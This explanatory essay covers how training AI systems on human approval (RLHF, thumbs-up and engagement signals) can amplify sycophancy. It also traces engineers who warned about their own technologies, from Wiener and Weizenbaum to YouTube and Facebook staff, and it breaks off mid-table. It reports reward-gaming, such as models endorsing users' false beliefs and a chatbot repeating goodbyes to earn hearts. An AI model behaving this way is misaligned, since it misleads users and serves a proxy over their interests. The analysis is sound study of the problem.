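# Early warnings from AI developers about systems trained on human approval, and why many of them stayed

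## How a system comes to be trained on human approval

Many AI products are trained partly on signs that people like them. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program first trained to predict the next word across a vast body of text. After this stage, the model can continue text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or tell the truth. Developers therefore train it further, using people's reactions to its answers to determine which answers become more likely. Social networks similarly use clicks and viewing time to rank posts. An approval signal is any measure of whether people liked an output, such as a rater's choice between two answers, a thumbs-up or a return visit the next day.

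Some of the people who built these systems said early on that training on approval would reward flattery, dependence and deception, yet many of them kept building. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the gap behind their worry. The training target is human approval, and an answer can win approval without being good. The size of this gap depends on the approval signal, and how much a model exploits it depends on how strongly training optimizes for approval.

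### Three approval signals

Paid raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to do this and related work for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) cautioned in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the resulting model reflected the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

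A rater's choice measures which answer looked better to someone with instructions, limited time and no stake in the outcome. It misses errors that take work to find. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries overlooked more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. In another experiment, a robot hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to an object instead of reaching for it, because the two looked alike on a flat image. The choice also depends on the question raters are asked. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Meta trained its character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were.

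Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users judge the answers themselves. Users at least know what they wanted, but few press the buttons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar signal, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's assistant, and found that about 0.1% of messages receive one. Hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to say goodbye. Correct but unwelcome answers rarely receive one, and a model that Han and colleagues built to predict hearts sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Nie and colleagues found a related pattern in thumbs-up data. Users pressed the button after the final answer but not after a clarifying question, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. Users also usually press the button before acting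 on the advice, so the signal doesn't reflect how the advice turned out.

These omissions matter once a model is trained to increase the signal. When Han and colleagues gave predicted hearts the larger of the two weights they tried, hearts from live users rose by 28% and the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In the training data, messages with that word had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. In some conversations, the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not left.

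Companies can collect usage figures without asking users to press a rating button. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, treated as a target. Companies usually measure it with an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares what they do. Meta's tests of its character chatbots ran for seven days each. They measured breadth, roughly the share of days on which a person used the chatbots, and depth, the amount of use among people who used them. The best new versions raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%. A return visit doesn't show whether the chatbot solved a problem or became a habit, or whether it gave the user comfort or made them dependent. A week-long test may also miss harms that build slowly.

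A usage total also can't be attributed to a single reply, so Meta's team could not train on it directly. They used it to choose between finished models, and built predictors of more immediate events, such as whether the user writes again within ten minutes. Other researchers have since used predicted user reactions as a source of reward. For *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), they used the logs of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform to train a model that predicts how a given user would react to a given item.

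In practice, a company combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour, and then running A/B tests that measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward.

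### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to turn approval into behaviour, trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model standing in for them, rate highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought it to modern neural networks, using video games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better clip in each pair. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to score with a hand-written rule. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same procedure to OpenAI's GPT-3.

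The procedure begins with comparisons. The model writes several answers to a prompt and a person says which is better. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. It gives each answer A a score r(A), and the scores translate into choices through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

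The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the gap grows. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This accounts for careless mistakes, but a bias that most raters share still affects the scores as if it were a difference in quality.

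In the last step the developers train the original model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from where it started. The usual objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A large β keeps the model close to home and a small β lets it chase reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for the kind of answer it has seen. It also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

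Version 12 of Meta's character chatbot is an example of over-optimisation, in which training pushes a measured stand-in for quality so far that real quality falls. Its win rate against its predecessor, as scored by the reward model fitted to user traffic, was 70.7%, well above the usual 50–65%. Yet in the A/B test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly moved. Engagement served as the measure of real quality here, though it is itself a stand-in for whatever good the chatbot did its users. Nie and colleagues afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a danger sign.

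The objective has an exact solution. For each possible answer,

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. With this formula, one can calculate how a mild preference among raters affects a model.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one agreeable and one accurate, and raters choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.405. A model that began at 50/50 ends with odds of exp(0.405 / β), which is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5, so the model gives the agreeable answer 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the model gives the agreeable answer about 98% of the time. The last column shows a model that began by giving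 the agreeable answer only 20% of the time.

| β | Agreeable answers, starting from 50% | Agreeable answers, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

Training can therefore turn a mild human preference into a near-rule. No rater in the example wants a flatterer, and raters choose the accurate answer 40% of the time. With no penalty, the best policy would be to give the agreeable answer every time, even if raters preferred it by only 51 to 49. The same effect can favor accuracy, which is much of the method's appeal. If raters pick the accurate answer 60% of the time, the same training at β = 0.1 makes the model accurate about 98% of the time.

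Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF is one of a family of methods that train on preferences, some of which do not use a separate reward model. The effect remains without that model. The method of Rafailov and colleagues trains directly on the comparisons but aims at the same optimum, so the table applies to it too.

### When training raises agreement

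The worked example gives every agreeable answer the same lead over every accurate one. In practice, a reward model may favour agreement on one question and correction on the next. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general condition. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests. The paper studies a form that can be checked, in which the model endorses a false belief revealed in the user's message.

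Take such a message and sort the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Compute exp(reward / β) for every answer and average it within each group, counting each answer by how likely the starting model is to give it. Training to the optimum raises the rate of agreement if and only if the agreeing group has the higher average. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so in their formulas a larger β means more pressure.)

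When the pressure is weak, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. When it is strong, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 2. Correcting answers then average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.2. If the two kinds start out equally common, training at β = 1 cuts agreement to about 38%, but the stronger pressure at β = 0.1 raises it above 99% because the charming answer outweighs all the others. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would miss this reversal.

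Shapira and colleagues add that a model already confident of the right answer can shift only a little, but this protection weakens as the pressure rises. With the reward gap from the earlier example and β = 0.1, a model that agrees 1% of the time at first ends up agreeing 37% of the time.

The reward gap comes from the raters. Under the weak-pressure condition, it depends on the average log-odds with which they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, which differs from a simple majority. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly below zero and gentle training reduces agreement. Raters who strongly reject the worst flattery can therefore offset a good deal of mild preference for agreement elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might lean towards agreement because a supportive answer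 feels kinder and because some raters share the user's misconception. From the second reason, they conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as users do whenever they give a thumbs-up. Agreement is only one of the biases that can enter this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to changes in the rater's own state.

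The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. The simplest link from raters to rewards also requires that human choices follow the preference formula, though a weaker version holds if the raters' bias is larger than the formula's error. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the result is a more reliable guide to the direction of drift than to its size. To see how often the drift would be towards agreeing with users' mistakes, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so the reward models favoured correction on the majority. However, the answers came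 from a model instructed to agree or to correct, and may differ from what a model would write without such instructions.

They propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses the user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty produces the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all those no more sycophantic than the starting model. In the 60% example, the penalty is 0.405, equal to the full reward gap, and the model returns to 50/50. The penalty does not remove sycophancy the starting model already had. They have not tested this minimal penalty in training, although they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder version reduced sycophancy. The penalty is hard to apply in practice because someone must supply a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement by tone or selective framing, and must know which user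 beliefs are false. The model may also learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### What counts as an early warning

From here on, an early warning means a concern that someone building the system recorded before the harm was public. The record may be a paper, a memo, an email or testimony about a dated conversation. The survey by Casper and colleagues doesn't qualify because most of its authors worked at universities. A remark by Ryan Lowe, who had co-led the InstructGPT team and left OpenAI, doesn't qualify either. His comment that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", preserved in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, came after OpenAI had explained what went wrong with GPT-4o.

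A warning counts here even if it was not proved correct, but it must be about training on human approval. Several of the people who worried about approval also worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people and possibly beyond their control. The two worries are separate. The arithmetic in the 60% example applies to ordinary chatbots, so someone can accept it while thinking superintelligence is remote. People can also fear superintelligence without giving any thought to approval ratings.

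## Engineers who objected to their own work, 1947–1987

Decades before anyone trained a chatbot on human approval, Norbert Wiener, Joseph Weizenbaum, three railway engineers in California and David Parnas argued that technologies they had worked on were dangerous or would not work. They faced the same choice that AI researchers faced later: refuse the work, argue from within, leave, or tell outsiders. None of them warned about approval signals, although Weizenbaum came close.

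### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts how Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. A shell takes time to reach a bomber, so the gun has to aim at where the aircraft will be. Wiener's device predicted that position from the aircraft's path so far. Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994) traces how this predictor grew into cybernetics, Wiener's general science of control and communication in animals and machines.

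After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft corporation asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody could assume that giving out scientific information was innocent. In his view, the atomic scientists had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted with it. He argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. He did not expect to publish any more work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage.

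Wiener knew his refusal would not slow the missile work. The paper belonged to the government, the researcher could request it from the government, and Wiener called his own protest "pro forma". He wanted other scientists to read the letter and decide for themselves what to do. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought Wiener's less scrupulous critics were more consistent. Wiener soon conceded part of this. In a passage of his book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he argued that scientists could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying to would only leave the techniques to worse people. This is an early form of replaceability, the claim that refusing a job changes little because someone else will do it. The concession does not undermine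 the letter, because Wiener based his refusal on what he was willing to take part in and did not promise any result.

Wiener's technical warning, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), starts from a checkers program developed at IBM. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up weighted features, such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning version also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that were won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the features and the goal but no longer understood many of the steps between them.

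Wiener worried about activities where, unlike in checkers, the score and the real aim can differ. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and it would learn whatever their rules counted as victory. If the rules were wrong, it might win on points by sacrificing national survival. In another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped it. Wiener concluded that where people cannot step in before a machine has finished acting, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

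Over-optimising an approval signal fits this description, though Wiener did not discuss approval. He also had a larger fear, that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

The most useful part of the paper for thinking about chatbots may be a medical comparison. Patients with locomotor ataxia have working muscles but cannot stand, because they cannot feel where their limbs are. Operators who can switch a machine off have a similar problem if they have no way of knowing when they should. A company that tracks only approval signals risks not knowing when to switch off its chatbot.

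### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held typed conversations on a shared computer at MIT. The program had no score to maximise and learned nothing from its users. It scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and split the sentence around it according to a template. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me", dropped the opening words, swapped the pronouns and put a stock phrase in front, producing "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it typed an empty remark or went back to something the user had said earlier.

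ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. This assumption preserves the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood", and Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker supplies the understanding. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never intended the program as a chatbot.

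Joseph Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, typed a few lines to it and then asked him to leave the room. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he concluded that a very short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The incident is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) found several versions of the published ELIZA dialogue, signs that it was edited before publication, and that later writers often confuse the secretary with the unnamed "young lady" in it. The story does support the narrower point that people may confide in a program even when they know it is only a program.

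ELIZA drew people in without any training to do so. Training a chatbot on approval signals such as return visits could make users feel even more understood.

Others thought the program could be used as a treatment. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had collaborated with Weizenbaum, promoted the idea of computer therapy, and their friendship ended over it. Weizenbaum argued in his book that computers should not be made to do certain tasks, even if they can. He thought they should not be given work that requires wisdom, because nobody knew how to make them wise. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the book "moralistic and incoherent", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. McCarthy thought computer therapy would be moral if it cured people, so a successful trial would settle the matter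 for him. Weizenbaum would still have objected, because the patient would be getting an imitation of another person's understanding.

Weizenbaum made these arguments as an MIT professor and stayed until he retired in 1988. In the interview *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), he recalled helping to design an early computer system for banks without thinking about its social effects. The work was "just too much fun". He said he changed his mind after about ten years at MIT, because of the Vietnam War, the civil rights movement and his knowledge of how German academics had behaved under Hitler. He had fled Germany as a teenager. He gave ELIZA a smaller part in this account than in his book. He also rejected the excuse that someone else would do the work, because it would justify anything.

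People read his book, but he saw little sign that it had influenced his profession. He told ben-Aaron that if many younger computer scientists were concerned, progress in computing might be somewhat slower.

### The BART engineers

Three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail network around San Francisco, lost their jobs within months of going over their managers' heads, whereas a professor could criticise the field for decades and keep his. BART's trains were to run at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control, and Westinghouse had won the contract for the control system in 1967. In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Unger reconstructed what happened from more than 40 documents. He sympathised with the three, and his first article on them started the debate in their profession.

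Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, spent ten months with the Westinghouse group that was building the control system and came back with grave doubts, which he set out in five memos beginning in April 1969. In one report he predicted that failures in the full system would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, sent similar memos, and managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, objected to how BART and its contractors supervised installation and testing, and to opening dates that he thought unrealistic. Managers did not act on any of this.

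In November 1971 the three went in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Friedlander reports that Hjortsvang saw this as a last attempt to get management's attention, and thought the worst outcome would be for Helix to go public. Helix took their case to the rest of the board and then to the press. In February 1972 the board backed management, by ten votes to two in most accounts. Management worked out who had talked to Helix and, about a week after the vote, told the three to resign. It fired them when they refused, and never gave written reasons.

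BART began carrying passengers that September. Three weeks later, on 2 October, a train received a wrong speed command, failed to slow down and ran off the end of the track at Fremont station, injuring several people. Accounts disagree about which part failed. IEEE Spectrum attributes the fault to a crystal oscillator, while Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* attributes it to a short circuit in a transistor. The three had warned that nobody was overseeing the control system properly, though they had not predicted this particular fault. A study for the state legislature and a panel of distinguished engineers both broadly confirmed their warning.

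Their profession gave them uneven help. The California Society of Professional Engineers investigated and sent the state senate a report that led to the legislature's study. Some of the society's officers then accused their own local chapter of breaking an ethics rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and praised the chapter, but the society soon dropped the matter, apparently under pressure from members who worked for BART's contractors.

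The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a much larger society, went further. The three had sued BART for $885,000, and in January 1975 the IEEE filed a brief with the court. Without taking a side on the facts, the IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten term that the engineer will protect public safety, so an employer who fires someone for doing so breaks the contract. Shortly afterwards BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000, and the three accepted. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely telling management that they were not behind Helix's intervention. Because they settled, no court ruled on the IEEE's argument in their case, though lawyers have used it in later ones.

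The engineers needed one to two years to rebuild their careers, and later felt they could not have justified acting otherwise. In 1978 the IEEE gave them an award, with $750 each, and set up a procedure to help members whose employers punished them for following its ethics code. ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, a critic's submission to the society, notes that in each of the three major cases the IEEE supported before 2005, help came only after the employer had fired the engineer.

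### Parnas and the missile shield

Unlike the BART engineers, who wanted their system fixed, David Parnas concluded that the system he had agreed to advise on could never be trusted. In 1983 President Reagan had proposed a shield that would destroy nuclear missiles in flight, which led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Parnas, a computer scientist, had advised the US Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, so military work as such did not trouble him. In May 1985 the SDI office asked him to join a panel on the computing needed to manage the battle. Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the panel had nine members and paid $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays, which he published that December as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

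The essays start from the point that software is harder to test than most other engineered things. Engineers can test a bridge at a few loads and infer how it will behave at the loads in between, because a slightly heavier load causes slightly more strain. In software, one unusual combination of inputs can change the result completely, and a large program has far too many combinations to test them all. Programmers usually deal with this by putting a program into use and repairing it when it fails.

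A missile shield rules that out, because nobody could rehearse a full attack and designers could not know in advance which missiles and decoys the enemy would send. The battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for relying on the software, even if it was not certain to fail, and a country that could not rely on its shield would keep its missiles.

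In *SDI* (1988), an essay on professional responsibility, Parnas wrote that he had asked other scientists to comment on this argument and that none disputed his technical conclusions. They told him the programme should continue because the research money would advance computer science. Parnas doubted this and thought it irrelevant. To him, it looked like fraud to take money for a shield while believing it impossible. He told an interviewer in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987) that he did not want to participate.

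Parnas is the only source for those conversations, and other experts disputed his conclusions in public. In the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, fellow panel member Charles Seitz said that "there are other opinions", and others thought that Parnas had judged too hastily a concept still in development. In 1986 the Eastport Study Group, which the SDI office had appointed to work on battle management, concluded that the computing and software were feasible. The group favoured a loosely coordinated design, in which each part of the defence would depend less on the others. So while some of the scientists who carried on may have stayed for the money, others believed in the work.

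Parnas was the first scientist hired by the SDI office who is known to have resigned, and his resignation brought a technical argument to the newspapers and a congressional committee. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gave him its Norbert Wiener Award in 1987. The research continued. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, but nobody can say how much Parnas contributed to that outcome, because the cost, the difficulty of the weapons themselves and the end of the Cold War also worked against the project.

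### Exit, voice and loyalty

Might Parnas have done more good by staying? *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, offers a way to think about this. It examines how firms, organisations and states find out that they are failing. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Exit is simple and does the organisation some harm, but it gives managers no explanation of what went wrong. Voice provides one, though it takes effort and managers can ignore it.

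A manager has more reason to listen to an engineer's objections if the engineer may otherwise resign, especially if the engineer would be hard to replace. This works only if the manager believes the threat and would mind losing the engineer. BART's managers evidently did not mind, since they fired all three engineers who had objected.

Actual departures can have the opposite effect. The people who care most about quality tend to notice a decline first and leave first, and they are also the people who would have complained hardest. In Hirschman's example, a public school gets worse, the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, and the public school loses the parents most likely to fight for it. The same can happen in a laboratory. Suppose four of its ten engineers object to a project, and the director will give way only if four people complain together. If two of the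 objectors resign early, the other two are too few to make the director give way, and the remaining engineers look more contented as a group than before.

Parnas's resignation removed a critic from the panel in just this way, but he made his objections public. Hirschman thought that leaving in public protest made particular sense where an organisation's work affects everyone, because those who leave are still affected by it, as a scientist who quits a missile project still lives in a world with the missiles.

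In Hirschman's theory, loyalty is an attachment that keeps people in an organisation when they could do better elsewhere. It can help voice by keeping the most concerned members long enough for them to object, but it can also delay both voice and exit. People who went through a long or painful selection to join are slow to admit that the organisation has gone wrong, because that would mean admitting their effort was wasted. Hirschman expected them to protest more fiercely once they did admit it.

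He saw a further trap for people who believe that things would get worse without them, since the worse the organisation becomes, the more reason they have to stay. He had in mind officials in President Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed. Their colleagues treated them as the official doubters. This eased the doubters' consciences and made their objections predictable, so the others could discount them in advance. Loyalty is hard to test as an explanation, though, because an employee who keeps quiet out of loyalty looks much like one who fears losing a salary.

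### When to go outside

Hirschman's theory concerns what works. The philosopher Richard De George asked what an engineer may do, and what an engineer must do, in *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981). De George was writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. He set five conditions for whistleblowing, which are moral and not legal ones:

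1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to an immediate superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other channels inside the company, if necessary up to the board.
4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer of the danger.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

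An employee may blow the whistle if the first three conditions hold, and must if all five do. The BART engineers had warned their superiors for years and then approached a board member, so they came close to meeting the first three, although Helix, not the engineers, went to the press. It is less clear whether they had a duty to go further. They had the memos, but after a vote of ten to two they had little reason to expect success.

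Michael Davis criticized this approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). De George's conditions treat the whistleblower as a bystander who can prevent harm without unreasonable sacrifice. Real whistleblowers usually suffer heavily and seldom prevent much, so under the fifth condition almost no one is obliged to speak out. Davis instead based the duty on complicity, arguing that people who have contributed to a wrong should reveal it because otherwise they continue to take part in it. On this view, an engineer who built a dangerous system has a stronger duty than an outsider with the same documents, even if speaking out is unlikely to succeed. However, someone who discovers a danger but had no part in creating it has little duty under Davis's theory.

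De George's conditions do not fit a system trained on approval well. Flattery may do a little harm to each of many people, which makes it hard to judge whether the harm is "serious and considerable", and the best evidence is usually in the company's own tests on its users.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, addresses similar issues in its current *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, adopted in 2018. The code asks members to avoid harm, put the public good at the centre of their work and evaluate systems thoroughly, taking extraordinary care with machine learning. If members cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. They have a duty to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, the code says only that whistleblowing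 "may be necessary", and it warns that careless reports can also cause harm. The ACM's heaviest penalty is expulsion, and people can build chatbots without being members.

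## Warnings inside companies that ranked feeds by engagement, 2009–2021

Companies used approval signals on a huge scale before anyone trained a chatbot on them. Like a chatbot, a feed can favour whatever people are likely to respond to, though it chooses among posts and videos made by other people instead of writing its own answers. Google's YouTube recommended videos to increase the time people spent watching. Facebook ordered posts partly by awarding points for likes, emoji reactions, comments and reshares. Employees at both companies warned that this rewarded outrage, and many of them stayed and tried to fix it.

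### Tristan Harris's slides

Tristan Harris, a designer whose start-up Google had bought, first complained more broadly about how products compete for attention. He told PBS that colleagues discussed whether a phone should buzz for every email, but he doubted that they discussed when email made people's lives better. In 2013 he circulated a slide deck inside Google called "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention". The psychologist Paul Marsden later published it in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*.

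Harris listed five human weaknesses that products exploit. People misjudge how long things take, so someone who taps a notification to see one photo may spend 20 minutes on Facebook. Unpredictable rewards keep them refreshing an inbox, as a slot machine keeps a gambler pulling the lever. They keep checking because they fear missing something important. Effortless scrolling gives them no pause to reconsider, and stress makes them more likely to give in to an urge.

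Harris did not expect companies to stop on their own, because successful products competed by exploiting these weaknesses and a company that stopped would lose growth to its rivals. Start-ups were too small to change this, but Google set the notification standards on more than half of the world's mobile phones. He proposed sending fewer notifications, grouping them into digests, and creating a team to set ethical standards for design, like the team Google already had for visual style. More than 1,500 employees joined his internal group.

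Harris also thought Google's incentives were sound, because its main business was answering searches and letting people get on with their lives. That was a poor description of YouTube, which had made watch time its goal the year before. One of his own slides gave a late night spent watching related videos as an example of the problem.

Harris spent three years as a "design ethicist" at Google, according to the Milken Institute, working out how technology should steer people's thoughts and actions. He left in 2016 to campaign from outside through a non-profit, Time Well Spent. According to Deutsche Telekom's profile of him, Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, adopted that phrase as a design goal in January 2018, and Apple and Google announced features for limiting phone use later that year. Marsden attributes Google's features to the 2013 deck. But Harris had campaigned publicly for two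 of the five years after the deck, so it is hard to say whether his warning inside Google or his campaign after leaving did more. The features did not change the goals of the ranking systems.

### Watch time at YouTube

In YouTube's early years, staff often dealt with harmful videos by hand. Micah Schaffer, who joined in 2006 and wrote policies for the site, recalled that when videos praising anorexia began to spread, moderators put age limits on some, removed others, and took others out of the recommendations. His account appears in the Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 investigation by the Bloomberg reporter Mark Bergen.

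In 2012 YouTube concluded that longer viewing would let it show more advertisements, and that recommendations were the best way to keep people watching. It set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, rewrote its recommendation system to meet that target, and reached it in October 2016. WBUR (2019) reported that by 2019 people spent about 700 million of those daily hours on videos the algorithm had recommended.

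Watch time has an advantage over clicks, since viewers who click on a misleading title soon leave the video. But an infuriating or false video can hold them to the end, and watch time doesn't reveal the problem. Someone asked Paul Covington, an engineer who had co-written a paper on the system, how engineers chose what to aim for. He replied that product managers picked the metric, "so it's not really left up to us."

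Guillaume Chaslot, a Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, objected that software built to maximise watch time will promote whatever holds attention, true or not. He became known for this argument after leaving Google, so it is weaker evidence of an early warning than a memo written while he worked there would be. He later advised the Center for Humane Technology, which Harris co-founded.

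Before leaving Google in 2016, Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer there, suggested that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules on the site but not recommend them. He reasoned that people who want to spread harmful material quickly learn where the line is and stay just inside it. YouTube turned him down but adopted much the same policy in January 2019.

In February 2018, a video claiming that victims of the Parkland school shooting were actors reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting recommendations on that page to vetted news sources. Managers refused, although YouTube began featuring established news outlets elsewhere on the site that July. Around the same time, an employee grouped far-right videos into a hypothetical category and showed that its engagement rivalled that of music, sport and gaming. More than 20 current and former employees spoke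 to Bergen, many anonymously, and their accounts suggested that leaders feared acting would reduce engagement. Five senior staff who had left in the previous two years privately said they did so because YouTube had failed to control extreme videos.

YouTube denied that it put engagement above everything else. It told Bergen that it had added a measure of "social responsibility" to its recommendations in late 2016 and had since also used satisfaction surveys. Inputs to the 2016 measure included shares, likes and dislikes, so YouTube was partly correcting one approval signal with others. In a survey, viewers at least look back on what they watched, but they can be satisfied with a video that has misled them.

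Google's leaders sometimes accepted the argument against engagement. In October 2017 Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive, proposed paying video makers according to how many people watched and for how long. Her superior, Sundar Pichai, rejected the plan. Two people familiar with the exchange said he worried that it would push viewers further towards what they already believed, while another said the scheme was too complicated. But blocking a new use of engagement was easier than giving up a target the company had already built its product around.

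### How Facebook scored a post

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research on well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a motive the company had publicised less in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and some inside Facebook feared people might eventually stop using it.

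The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Each response to a post earned points, which Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, took from an internal note of December 2017:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
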